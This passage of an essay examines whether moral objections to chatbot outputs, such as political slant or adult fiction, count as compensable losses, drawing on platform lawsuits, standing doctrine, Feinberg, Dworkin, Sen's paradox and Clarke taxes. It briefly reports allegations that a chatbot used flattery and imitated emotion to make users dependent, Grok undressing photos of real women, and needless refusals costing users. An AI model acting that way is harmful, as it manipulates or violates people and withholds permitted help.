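None of the plaintiffs above is suing simply because a chatbot is too liberal or too conservative. In 2021, Florida and Texas tried to let social media users sue over that kind of complaint. Florida let users sue large platforms that removed their posts or accounts without notice or applied moderation rules inconsistently. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed, and let affected users sue to have their posts restored.

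Trade groups for the platforms challenged both laws. One appeals court blocked most of Florida's and another upheld Texas's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court set aside both decisions and sent the cases back because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. The majority also said that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it decides what to put in a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of opinion, which Texas had more or less admitted was its aim.

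It's unclear how far this applies to a chatbot. A feed arranges what other people wrote, while a model generates new text that no employee has read. The judge in Garcia was not prepared to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. If higher courts agree with her, a legislature would have more room to let users sue over slant. It would still need to define a neutral answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic could not fully agree even on how to measure neutrality.

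Plaintiffs have found a way around *Moody* by suing over design. In 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child who used their platforms, and awarded millions of dollars. The judge let the verdict stand in June. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge reasoned that *Moody* concerned content, while the plaintiff's harm came from features such as Instagram's own. That reasoning helps the families suing over deaths, but it doesn't help much with political disputes, since a person who dislikes a slanted answer is objecting to its content.

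Donald Trump did get money over political moderation. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended his accounts after the January 6 riot, and he sued all three in July 2021, arguing that they had acted as an arm of the government and violated his right to free speech. A federal judge dismissed the Twitter suit in 2022. After Trump won the 2024 election, Facebook's owner, Meta, settled for $25 million, X (formerly Twitter) for about $10 million, and YouTube for $24.5 million.

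All three companies had already restored his accounts by March 2023, so the $59.5 million didn't pay for their return. It didn't establish a right for other users either. A few people who had sued alongside him received a share, but the many others whose posts the platforms had removed got nothing. Given how the Twitter case had gone, one might reasonably suspect that the companies were paying for good relations with a president rather than for the harm of a suspension. They would deny it, and a settlement doesn't require them to explain. Whatever their reasons, a company can gain enough from settling with a powerful claimant to justify paying, even if the legal claim is weak. A campaigner who wants ChatGPT to give different answers on immigration rarely has that much power.

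### Giving women a claim over pornography

In the early 1980s the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin tried to turn a common moral complaint about pornography into a civil rights claim. Earlier laws had treated obscenity as an offense against public decency and left enforcement to the police. MacKinnon and Dworkin argued that pornography harmed women as a group by teaching men to treat them as inferiors, and that women should therefore be able to bring claims themselves. Indianapolis adopted a version of the ordinance they had drafted in 1984.

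It defined pornography as the "graphic sexually explicit subordination of women, whether in pictures or in words", and listed the forms this could take. A woman could bring a complaint over the sale of such material "as a woman acting against the subordination of women", even if she did not appear in it. City officials could then order the seller to stop and to compensate her for her losses. Because the definition included words, it would have covered some of the fiction an adult mode could produce today.

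Booksellers and others sued, and a federal appeals court struck the ordinance down in *American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985). The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion in 1986. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted the city's premises about the harm pornography did, which its defenders usually denied. He agreed that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it, and he connected this to lower pay at work and violence against women. He wrote that this only showed how powerful pornography was as speech. The ordinance banned explicit material that portrayed women as subordinate but allowed it if it portrayed them as equals, so it penalized speech for expressing a view of women that the city disapproved of.

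Easterbrook was more receptive to the parts about coercion. He thought a state could certainly punish someone who used force or fraud to get a woman to perform in a film, though he did not save those parts of the ordinance. A coerced performer, like the people whose photographs Grok altered, has a complaint about what somebody did to her. Legislators have had much more success in giving such people a claim.

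Minnesota created a right to sue in May 2026, when it banned tools that make nude images of identifiable people from ordinary pictures. The right belongs to the person depicted and to the state's attorney general. xAI challenged the law in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the company does not contest the state's interest in stopping the distribution of fake nudes of people who haven't consented, and argues only that the law also bans many images the Constitution protects. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and called the harm from this technology "undisputed".

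The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in Congress, would create a similar federal claim against people who knowingly make, share or request sexually explicit deepfakes. Labeling an image as fake would not protect them, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. That differs from *Walters*, where warnings about errors helped OpenAI. A woman in a fake nude has a complaint even if every viewer knows it is fake. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by early December. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warned that the bill would have to start again if the House did not act before the session ended.

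### States suing for the public

A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue over harms too widely spread for any one person to pursue. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The main charge in the October suits, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent and used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent.

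These suits partly solve the problem of diffuse stakes. A parent who wouldn't have paid for ChatGPT if the safety claims had been more modest has lost perhaps $20, and no lawyer would take that case. The attorney general can pursue it for everyone. But civil penalties usually go to the state, so the parent may never get the $20 back. A company can also answer a charge of deception by changing what it says about the product. If OpenAI replaced its reassurances with a blunt warning, much of the main charge would no longer apply to future users, even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

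An attorney general is also a politician, and may share the convictions of the people who object. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, which he treated as possible consumer deception. His complaint was about what a fair answer would be. It would be hard to say which consumer had lost what, but consumer law let him pursue the complaint without identifying anyone who had lost money.

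### Why federal courts turn away people who only object

Before a federal court in the United States considers whether a plaintiff is right, it decides whether the plaintiff has standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case. Under the usual test, from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiff needs an injury that is concrete and particular to them, that the defendant's conduct caused, and that a court could remedy. A person whose only complaint is that the government or a company is breaking the law has what courts call a generalized grievance, which they leave to the legislature because every other citizen shares it.

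The Supreme Court has said that losing even a small amount of money is ordinarily enough of an injury to give someone standing to sue. A user who lost 50 cents because a company breached its contract could therefore have standing, but someone who is only upset that strangers can read sexual fiction could not.

The closest decision on this point is *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which doctors who opposed abortion sued the Food and Drug Administration for making the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The doctors didn't prescribe or take the drug, and all nine Supreme Court justices held that they lacked standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh accepted that their moral objections were sincere, but wrote that "a plaintiff's desire to make a drug less available for others" was not enough. He suggested that they take their objections to regulators, Congress and the voters.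 A court would give much the same advice to someone who wants an adult mode to be less available to others.

For a long time, lower courts in effect made an exception for religious displays, often hearing suits from people offended by a cross or the Ten Commandments they came across on public land. That was hard to reconcile with *Valley Forge Christian College v. Americans United* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that distress at seeing conduct one disagrees with is not an injury. In a 2019 case over a cross-shaped war memorial in Maryland, Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that these "offended observers" should not have standing. He repeated the argument in 2023. The Court has not adopted his rule, but the mifepristone decision suggests that other justices have little sympathy for plaintiffs whose only injury is disapproval.

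Legislatures can't fix this just by passing a law that lets people sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. Federal law gave all of them a claim, but the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business had standing to seek damages for the false flag. It compared the other 6,332 files to insulting letters left unsent in a desk drawer. By the same reasoning, if Congress passed a law entitling everyone who disapproves of a chatbot's answers to $1,000, federal courts probably could not award it.

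State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are more generous than federal courts. An objection can also be correct and important even if the person raising it lacks standing to bring it before a federal judge. The mifepristone doctors might have been right about the drug, but they had nothing that the agency could have paid them for.

### Compensation or a penalty

The laws above all give someone the right to sue, but they don't all compensate a loss. An extreme example is Texas's 2021 abortion law, often called SB 8, which lets almost any private person sue someone who helps with a prohibited abortion. The plaintiff doesn't have to know the woman or have been affected by the abortion.

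| Law | Who can bring a claim | What they can get | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis ordinance, 1984 | Any woman, over the sale of covered material | An order to stop, and restored losses | Struck down in 1985 |
| Florida platform law, 2021 | Users moderated inconsistently or without notice | Up to $100,000 a claim, plus actual damages | Sent back to lower courts in 2024 |
| Texas platform law, 2021 | Users moderated for their viewpoint | A court order and legal costs, but no damages | Sent back to lower courts in 2024 |
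| Texas abortion law, 2021 | Almost anyone | At least $10,000 | A state judge dismissed a stranger's suit in 2022 |
| Minnesota nudification law, 2026 | The person depicted | Up to three times actual damages, plus punitive damages | In force while xAI challenges it |
| DEFIANCE Act (bill) | The person depicted | $150,000 or $250,000, or actual damages | Passed the Senate only |

One way to test these claims is to check whether the payment depends on the plaintiff's loss. Under Minnesota's law, someone who lost a job over a fake image can recover more than someone who deleted it within the hour, so the payment depends on the loss, even if the law then multiplies it. The $10,000 in Texas doesn't depend on what happened to the plaintiff, because it is a reward for enforcing a rule. The Texas platform law doesn't offer damages, which suggests that legislators wanted platforms to carry more conservative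 posts and cared little about compensating for those already removed.

Another test is whether the legislature would be content for the company to pay and carry on, as a factory may keep running its machines if it compensates its neighbors for the noise. Minnesota's legislators clearly didn't want that for nudification. They decided that the practice was wrong and set a penalty high enough to stop it. According to FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company*, the statute adds a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use to the damages owed to victims, and Senator Erin Maye Quade, one of the bill's sponsors, said that it "simply requires" services to have the function "turned off".

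Sexual harassment law would have given MacKinnon a good reply to the suggestion that Indianapolis invented its victims. In the 1970s she had argued that sexual harassment at work was a form of sex discrimination, when many judges saw it as a private matter. Women who lost their jobs for refusing a supervisor's advances had suffered a loss long before courts recognized it, and the new claim compensated them for it. She believed the ordinance would do the same for people harmed by pornography. Courts and legislatures can be slow to recognize an injury, so the lack of an existing claim doesn't prove that nobody has been hurt.

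A plaintiff in a harassment case must show what happened to her, but the sales provision of the Indianapolis ordinance had no such requirement. If two women had never seen a particular magazine and disagreed about whether it injured them, the one who thought it did could act on behalf of both.

Every legal claim rests on an earlier judgment about who is entitled to what, such as that a reputation or a book belongs to its holder. In defamation and copyright, people settled this long ago, and even the defendants mostly accept it. Google doesn't argue that it may call an innocent man a rapist. Minnesota's legislators passed their ban by 197 votes to 1, and xAI says it shares part of the aim. When both sides agree that the victim has been wronged, courts can move on to deciding how much the victim is owed.

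People who argue over political answers and adult fiction have no such agreement. Suppose one state made the company pay $1,000 to any user whose chatbot showed a liberal slant, and a neighboring state made it pay $1,000 to any user whose chatbot had been adjusted to remove one. The same answer could then cost the company $1,000 in one state and nothing in the other, though both users had lost the same amount.

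## Is a moral objection to other people's use a loss that money can make good?

If a legislature let everyone who is upset that a chatbot writes sexual fiction for strangers sue for compensation, a court would have to decide what each of them had lost. An objector who never uses the product has the same income, safety and free time as before. The only difference is that other people are doing something he thinks is wrong. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether that is a loss, and those who think it is disagree about whether money could make up for it.

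### Wrongs with no one to pay

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* (1987), divided the evils that people cause into two classes. Grievance evils give somebody a personal complaint. They include injuries, violations of rights, and freeloading that leaves the other person no worse off but takes advantage of him. "Free-floating" evils wrong nobody in particular. Feinberg's possible examples included incest between a consenting mother and her adult son, and defaming people who died long ago. Another was profiting by pandering to other people's debased tastes, which is close to what some critics would say about a company that sells an adult mode. Feinberg didn't claim that any of these is evil, but argued that the criminal law should leave them alone even if they are.

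This doesn't commit Feinberg to keeping morality out of the law. His opponent, the English judge Patrick Devlin, had pointed out that courts punish a cruel killer more than a merciful one, so they must already care about wickedness. Feinberg agreed, but only about wickedness that threatens other people's rights. A man who jaywalks to ogle a woman shouldn't pay a larger fine than one who jaywalks because he is late for the dentist. By the same reasoning, a liberal can condemn Grok's undressing of real women in the strongest moral terms and still not want to stop an adult from reading a sexual story.

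Feinberg also explained why a free-floating evil leaves no one to pay. "Retribution" originally meant paying a victim, or the victim's family, to give up revenge. That arrangement requires someone with a grievance. If a vice has no victim, it is unclear who could demand satisfaction or how much would be enough.

Feinberg looked for other possible victims. A thief wrongs the person he steals from, and lawmakers don't acquire a personal claim against him because he broke their rules. When Johnny steals Billy's candy, Johnny's parents are angry, but he has wronged Billy rather than them, unless he did it to defy them. A believer may think that private vice wrongs God, but Feinberg replied that no government has a convincing claim to collect on God's behalf.

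Being upset is a harder case, because Feinberg thought the law could prevent offense as well as harm. Someone whose screen fills with explicit text he never asked for has a grievance. But Feinberg argued in *Offense to Others* (1985) that someone who is upset merely to know that strangers are reading such text is upset because he thinks the act is wrong, not the other way around. He would presumably say it was just as wrong if he had never heard about it.

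Legal moralists think that the state may sometimes forbid an act because it is immoral, even if it harms or offends nobody except people who consented. They can accept everything Feinberg says about payment, and agree that nobody is owed money when there is no victim, but still think an act wrong enough to forbid. Feinberg's own list of victimless wrongs includes gladiatorial contests between volunteers. Plenty of people who would let adults read erotica would want the police to stop the gladiators, even if everyone had signed a release. Feinberg answered that, without an aggrieved victim, it is doubtful that any such evil could outweigh the loss of freedom, though this doesn't completely rule out the moralist's position.

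Another reply is that these evils aren't really free-floating. The legal philosopher Robert George reviewed the book in which Feinberg expanded his argument, in *Moralistic Liberalism and Legal Moralism* (1990). In *Making Men Moral* (1993), George argued that vice corrupts the person who indulges in it, sets an example for others, and damages the "moral ecology" in which everyone's character develops. On this view, strangers do have a stake in what an adult reads in private. A mother might say that raising sons is harder in a town where many men get sexual attention from software, even if her sons never use it.

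That is a claim about a loss of her own, and evidence could count for or against it. Payment would still be an awkward remedy, since a $500 check would not change the town. Compensating the users for the damage to their characters would be even odder, because they chose the product and the money would encourage them to keep using it.

Devlin's main argument was also about consequences. He thought shared moral beliefs hold a society together, so that flouting them is a little like treason. As Murphy points out in *Legal Moralism and Liberalism*, this argument doesn't require the beliefs to be true. Murphy reads Devlin as caring about social harm, in a very broad sense, and differing from liberals mostly over the evidence. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared Devlin's evidence to the Emperor Justinian's evidence that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Murphy thinks the comparison is too harsh,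 though he finds Devlin's evidence flimsy.

A critic who applies Devlin's argument to sexual chatbots, saying that they weaken society, is claiming a diffuse stake. The objection is free-floating only if the critic would hold it even without that effect.

### What the money would replace

Even when a person has clearly lost something, money can serve two different purposes. In *Theories of compensation* (2010, first published in 1989), the political philosopher Robert Goodin describes compensation as a way to right what would otherwise be wrongful injuries. Page and Heyward's *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (2017) explains the two forms Goodin thought it could take.

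Means-replacing compensation replaces what people lost with something that serves the same end equally well. A farmer whose tractor is ruined in a storm uses the compensation to buy another and goes on farming. Ends-displacing compensation helps people pursue different ends and leaves them as well off overall, by their own reckoning, as they were before the loss. If the sea takes the farm, the farmer might get money to move inland and train as an electrician. He may end up just as satisfied, but he has had to change his life plans. Page and Heyward therefore think that ends-displacing compensation is inferior and suitable only when nothing can restore the original means.

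Their best example is the caribou that some Inuit groups hunt. Climate change threatens the herds, which provide food, but a petition that Inuit groups filed in 2005 also described the hunt as a central part of their way of life, with its own skills and knowledge. Meat from a shop could replace the food, but it wouldn't replace that part of their lives.

Suppose a woman thinks that a model offering sexual companionship corrupts the people who use it, and the company offers her $500 to accept the model. If she mainly fears that her teenage son will get access to it, the money could buy filtering software or help with supervision. She would still be trying to bring him up as she thinks right, and the payment would replace some of her means of doing so.

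If she wants a society in which people look to each other for sex and affection, $500 can't buy her that. She could spend it on a weekend by the sea, and she might enjoy it enough to end up as content as she would have been without the chatbot. But the company would in effect be paying her to care about something else.

She could also give the $500 to a charity that helps people who want to stop using pornography. This comes closer to replacing the means, because the charity might bring more people to live as she thinks they should than the model draws away. It could satisfy an objector who wants less corruption in total, but not one who thinks the company does wrong each time its model writes such a story, since most people don't believe a wrongdoer can make a wrong acceptable by funding a good cause.

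To tell which kind of objector it is dealing with, the company could follow Page and Heyward's suggestion and listen to how people describe the thing at risk. Someone who values land as a means will talk about what it produces, while someone who considers it a sacred burial site will explain how it became sacred and tell stories about it. The test isn't perfect, since someone hoping for a larger payment could learn to tell a moving story.

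Page and Heyward doubt that any sum could fully compensate for losses such as that of an ancestral burial site. They suggest offering "satisfaction" as well as money, which includes public apologies, memorials and a commitment to prevent a recurrence. A company that plans to keep selling its adult mode can't sincerely make that commitment.

Even for an ordinary victim, money may not make up for everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick considers people fully compensated if the act and the payment together leave them no worse off than if neither had happened. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, imagines a bully who keeps violating someone's rights and fully compensates him each time. The victim is never worse off, but the bully has only agreed to pay for treating him badly. Hayenhjelm thinks payment can put a wrong right if it also expresses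 regret. Even that would be a problem for the woman with the $500, because the company hasn't wronged her and would be apologizing to the wrong person.

Goodin also warned against assuming that a society may do anything to people as long as it compensates them. It may do some things without compensation, such as closing an unsanitary restaurant or quarantining someone with smallpox. Other policies are permissible only with compensation, and some are impermissible even with it. A liberal would say that a company may offer adults sexual fiction without paying the people who disapprove. A legal moralist may say that the company shouldn't offer it, however much it pays them. On either view, paying the objectors is irrelevant. Payment would matter only to someone who thinks that adults may have the fiction provided that their disapproving neighbors are compensated, and very few people argue for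 that.

### Whether distress should count

Economists have more reason than most to take seriously the idea that a moral objection is a loss, because they usually treat any unwanted effect on other people as a cost. In their paper on the rules for protecting entitlements, Calabresi and Melamed call costs that come from moral disapproval "moralisms". In their example, Marshall, a sensitive man, is unhappy because Taney sells himself into slavery or sells a kidney. Marshall might also be offended that Taney chooses to read pornography. They distinguish this from paternalism, in which Marshall wants to stop Taney for Taney's own good.

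In principle Marshall could pay Taney not to sell the kidney. But many people share Marshall's objection, and each would rather let the others pay. The state could charge the buyer for their distress, but nobody has an acceptably objective way to measure it. Calabresi and Melamed recognized the distress as a real loss but saw no workable way to compensate for it, so they concluded that the state must either ignore it or, if it seems great enough, forbid the sale.

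Calabresi returned to the subject in *The Future of Law and Economics* (2016). *On the (methodological) future of Law and Economics* describes the book as an attempt to bring back values and tastes that economic analysis of law usually leaves out. Calabresi was particularly interested in "merit goods", which many people don't want an ordinary market to distribute. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, his examples include education, health care, vital organs and campaign finance. Some people mind that a kidney has a price at all, and he counts their discomfort as a moral cost. He would treat something as a merit good when changing how it is sold reduces moral costs the most and harms incentives the least.

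Economists have a good argument for counting moral objections as losses. If a man would pay $10 a year to keep some trees in view, an economist counts the $10 without asking whether his fondness for trees is justified. If he would pay $10 a year to live in a country where nobody sells kidneys, it seems arbitrary to count zero. He may have thought much harder about kidneys than about trees. Legislators will also ban kidney sales whether or not the analysis includes distress like his, and an economist who ignores their main reason can't help them find a ban that does less damage.

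But it is hard to decide which moral objections should count as losses. The Cato review asks whether people who regard an appendectomy as a merit good would say the same of cosmetic surgery. The problem is worse with chatbots because people use them for nearly everything. If distress over sexual fiction counts, so does a devout person's distress that a model will help someone leave their religion.

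The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that preferences of this sort should not count at all. He was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how far they secure the greatest benefit to all concerned (the definition Goodin adopts in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*). Much of its appeal is that everyone's benefit counts equally. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one does or receives, from external preferences, about what other people should do or receive. He thought external preferences corrupt the utilitarian calculation.

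Dworkin's example is a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a theater. Some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes, or because they think theaters are immoral. If the town counts these preferences, swimmers benefit from other people's good opinion of them as well as from their own wishes, which he called double counting. Actors and audiences lose partly because their neighbors think little of them.

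To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a million adults would each value an opt-in setting for sexual fiction at $20 a year, and 50 million people who would never use it each suffer 50 cents' worth of distress because it exists.

| Whose preferences count | Total for the setting | Total against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | $20 million | $0 | Allow |
| Users and 50 million objectors | $20 million | $25 million | Forbid |
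| Users, objectors, and 40 million non-users who are glad that adults can choose | $40 million | $25 million | Allow |

The users want the same thing in all three rows, so the decision depends on what bystanders think of them and could change again after a good advertising campaign. Dworkin's rule would exclude the 40 million supporters as well as the 50 million objectors. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty* (1859), comparing a person's feeling for his own opinion with the feeling of someone offended that he holds it. He thought they were no more alike than an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it.

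Dworkin applied his view to pornography in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981). He was responding to a British government committee, chaired by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which had proposed leaving the written word unrestricted and limiting explicit pictures to shops that adults choose to enter. The committee defended this largely by appealing to the long-run benefits of free expression. Dworkin doubted that those benefits would always favor allowing pornography, and he didn't want the freedom to depend on them. He proposed a right of moral independence, under which people should not lose a liberty just because officials or other citizens think their way of life is ignoble or wrong. This right is a trump, meaning that it defeats a ban even when the ban would make more people happy.

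He was more willing to accept limits on public display, though he saw a difficulty in the mixed motives behind them. A shopper who dislikes passing explicit posters on the way to the grocer may want pleasant surroundings, which is a personal preference, but may also despise the people who buy what the posters advertise, which is an external one. An opt-in setting on a chatbot puts nothing on public display, so a non-user who still objects, and who doesn't fear harm to himself or his family, seems to have only the external preference left.

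Hart, who had opposed Devlin, rejected the charge of double counting. A non-swimmer who votes for the pool has one preference, and the town counts it once. If the town ignored it, he would count for less than everyone else. People who lose such a vote have been outnumbered, but not necessarily treated as inferior.

Dworkin answered with the example of a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less than other people's. A utilitarian can't give weight to that preference and still claim to treat everyone equally, because the preference is itself a rival theory of who should count. The argument is convincing about the Nazi, but less clearly so about someone who wishes the users of sexual fiction well and thinks the fiction is bad for them. Dworkin would presumably say that this person also wants to take away a liberty because of their own opinion about how others should live.

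A further problem with counting the distress is that many objectors wouldn't recognize it as their complaint. If the distress were the whole harm, a company could remove it by running the adult mode in secret, or objectors could take a pill that stopped them from minding. Most would think that neither solution addressed their objection. If asked why slavery should be illegal, Calabresi and Melamed's Marshall would surely talk about what it does to Taney before he mentioned his own unhappiness.

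Distress may still be worth reducing where that is easy, for example by keeping the setting off by default and not advertising it to people who don't want it. But an economist who enters 50 cents for the objector has measured only how the objector feels about the fiction, not whether he is right about it.

### One copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*

The economist Amartya Sen found a conflict that arises even if nobody tries to put a price on distress. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he imagined a single copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, a prude and someone who would enjoy the book. A London jury had acquitted the novel's publisher of obscenity ten years earlier.

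| | The prude | The other man |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | No one reads it | The prude reads it |
| Second choice | The prude reads it | The other man reads it |
| Last choice | The other man reads it | No one reads it |

The prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let it influence someone who would like it. The other man wants to read it, but he would rather the prude had to.

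Sen wanted a rule for ranking the three outcomes that respects two principles. The first is a minimal form of liberty, which lets each person decide at least one matter that is his own business, such as whether he reads a book. The second is the Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank it higher. The rule also has to work whatever preferences people have. These demands conflict, even though each looks modest.

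1. Compare the prude reading the book with no one reading it. The only difference is what the prude reads, so he decides. He prefers no one, so no one reading ranks above the prude reading.
2. Compare the other man reading it with no one reading it. Here the other man decides, and he wants to read. The other man reading ranks above no one reading.
3. Compare the prude reading it with the other man reading it. Both men prefer that the prude read it. By the Pareto principle, the prude reading ranks above the other man reading.

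The first two steps rank the other man reading highest and the prude reading lowest. The third ranks the prude reading above the other man reading, so the ranking is circular. Whichever outcome society picks, one of the two principles favors a different one. Sen proved that no rule can meet all of these demands for every possible set of preferences.

The result is surprising because the Pareto principle seems hard to object to. But the unanimity in the third step comes entirely from the two men's interest in each other's reading. If each cared only about his own, the prude would want to avoid the book and the other man would want to read it, so both would prefer that the other man read it, and the circle would disappear. Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences would therefore solve Sen's problem, although anyone who finds that exclusion arbitrary will find the solution arbitrary too.

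Several writers proposed a contract instead. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, for example, argued in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights when this gets them something they prefer. If each man does as he likes, the prude leaves the book alone and the other man reads it. Both would prefer the reverse, so the prude can promise to read the book in return for the other man's promise not to. Neither is forced to agree, and giving up a freedom is one way of using it. On this view, Sen had described a trade that would suit both men, similar to what Toby Ord later called moral trade.

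One of Sen's two main replies was about enforcement. Once the prude has the book, he would still rather that no one read it, so he has a good reason to leave it unread and say he finished it. The other man has a good reason to read it anyway. To enforce the contract, someone would have to watch what both men read at home, and Sen thought this would threaten liberty more than the original problem did.

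Sen also replied that the two men might not want to sign the contract. The other man may be amused by the thought of the prude reading Lawrence and still believe that the prude's reading is none of his business. In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), Sen suggested that people can have a preference about someone else's life without wanting it to count in a public decision. He showed that the conflict can be avoided if even one person leaves such preferences out of the decision because they respect the others' rights.

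The contract is more persuasive when it concerns conduct that both sides can see. If two neighbors agree that one will take down a flag and the other a billboard, each can check by looking out of the window. It is much harder to check what someone reads or asks a chatbot.

### The same conflict with a chatbot

A model can write as many stories as people request, so they don't have to compete for a copy, but their wishes can still conflict. Suppose an adult wants erotica from a model, an objector doesn't want it made, and each can decide whether to request a story. Suppose also that the adult thinks reading one would do the objector good. They rank the four possible outcomes as follows, with 1 as the best.

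| Who gets a story | Objector's ranking | Adult's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 4 |
| Only the objector | 2 | 2 |
| Only the adult | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the other does, the objector does better by not requesting a story, and the adult does better by requesting one. If both are free to choose, only the adult gets a story. Both rank this outcome third and would prefer that only the objector got one.

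Few real users, however, care whether their critics read erotica. If the adult cares only about his own access, he no longer wants to trade places with the objector, so they share no preference that could conflict with liberty. They still disagree, because every change that would please the objector takes something from the adult. Sen's paradox therefore applies when each side wants to control the other's choices, whereas in the dispute over adult modes usually only the objector does.

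A payment can lead two people to prefer the same outcome when they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose access is worth $20 a year to the adult, and the objector would pay up to $30 a year for him to go without it. If the objector pays him $25 a year, both are better off, and Coase's reasoning suggests that they should make the deal. If the adult is free to sell his access, the deal doesn't violate his liberty.

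In practice the objector would be foolish to pay. To check that the adult was keeping the agreement, he would have to read the adult's chats with every model and search the adult's computer for open-weight ones, which is a worse form of Sen's enforcement problem. People who had never wanted erotica could switch the setting on to be paid to switch it off. If a million adults use the setting, stopping them all at $25 each would cost $25 million a year. The objector would find, like Marshall, that his fellow objectors were waiting for someone else to pay.

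The adult or the company could instead pay the objector. The objector currently can't stop the adult, so he has nothing to sell. A law could give him a veto, but if every objector had one, a single person who refused to sell could block a million users. The state could let the company override the veto at a set price, but setting that price would require the objective measure of distress that Calabresi and Melamed thought was missing.

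Suppose the objector had a legal veto over the stories and accepted $5,000 to give it up. The model would then write the same stories for the same adult. If the objector had mainly wanted to stop feeling upset, the money might well make up for it. If he had meant it when he said the stories were wrong, he would have the same reason to object as before, and he would also have to explain why he took the money.

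## Could diffuse stakes be priced and settled collectively?

A court can't measure how much a stranger's sexual fiction bothers someone who disapproves of it, and 100 million users who each lose 50 cents to needless refusals won't negotiate over their losses. Economists have proposed asking all of these people to state how much money a rule is worth to them, using a negative number if they oppose it. If the total is above zero, the rule passes, and the organizers charge people according to their answers.

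The difficulty is getting honest answers. People will exaggerate if answering is free, and offer too little if they must pay whatever they offer. Friedman's *Tactics To Reveal Truth* compares buying an apple with bidding for a political candidate. You would pay up to what the apple is worth to you, but for the candidate you would pay only his value to you multiplied by the tiny chance that your bid decides the election.

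### A Clarke tax on one rule

The economist Edward Clarke published a solution in 1971, a tax that people pay only if their answer changes the result. The tax equals the net loss that the change causes everyone else. It is the best-known of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, named after three economists who worked on the idea separately.

Suppose a company is deciding whether its chatbot should answer a type of question it now refuses, and only three people have a stake. The change is worth $30 to A and $25 to B, and C would pay $40 to prevent it. The net value is $15, so the change passes.

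| Person | Stated value | Total without this person | Result without this person | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$30 | −$15 | Fails | $15 |
| B | +$25 | −$10 | Fails | $10 |
| C | −$40 | +$55 | Passes | $0 |

A can't lower this tax by lying, because the $15 depends only on what B and C reported. If A reports any value above $15, the change passes and A pays $15. If A reports less than $15, the change fails, and A gives up a $30 benefit to avoid a $15 tax. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If the change were worth only $10 to A, claiming $30 would mean paying $15 for it. C could block the change by claiming a loss of more than $55, but would then owe $55 to avoid a $40 loss.

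The organizers now have $25, and C has lost $40 and received nothing. Giving C the money would give C a reason to exaggerate, because the amount collected depends on the loss C reports. If C claimed a loss of $54, the change would still pass by $1, but A would owe $29 and B would owe $24, so C would collect $53 for a real loss of $40.

Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, explained Clarke's idea to economists who had mostly ignored it. They accepted that losers would go uncompensated, since offering to cover people's losses encourages them to report larger ones. The tax revenue had to be wasted or given to people who hadn't voted, and they suggested, among other things, that two communities could swap their surpluses. They didn't think the waste would matter much in a large group. They estimated that if all US citizens voted on the federal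 budget this way, the taxes would total about $2,000.

Later economists tried to return the money. In 1979 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that in many settings no scheme can always pick the most valuable option, make honesty everyone's best policy whatever others do, and have no money left over (recounted in *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, 2016). A scheme can get close with rebates, as long as nobody's rebate depends on their own answer. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, proved that for a shared project such as a bridge, the share of the benefit lost to unreturned money approaches zero as the group grows, even in the worst case. The guarantee improves very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of people, which is about 2.6 for a million people and 3.1 for eight billion.

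Even a perfect rebate wouldn't compensate C for the loss, because the organizers can't base it on what C says the loss is. A Clarke tax is a way to find the more valuable decision, and it leaves C uncompensated, like a voter on the losing side of an election.

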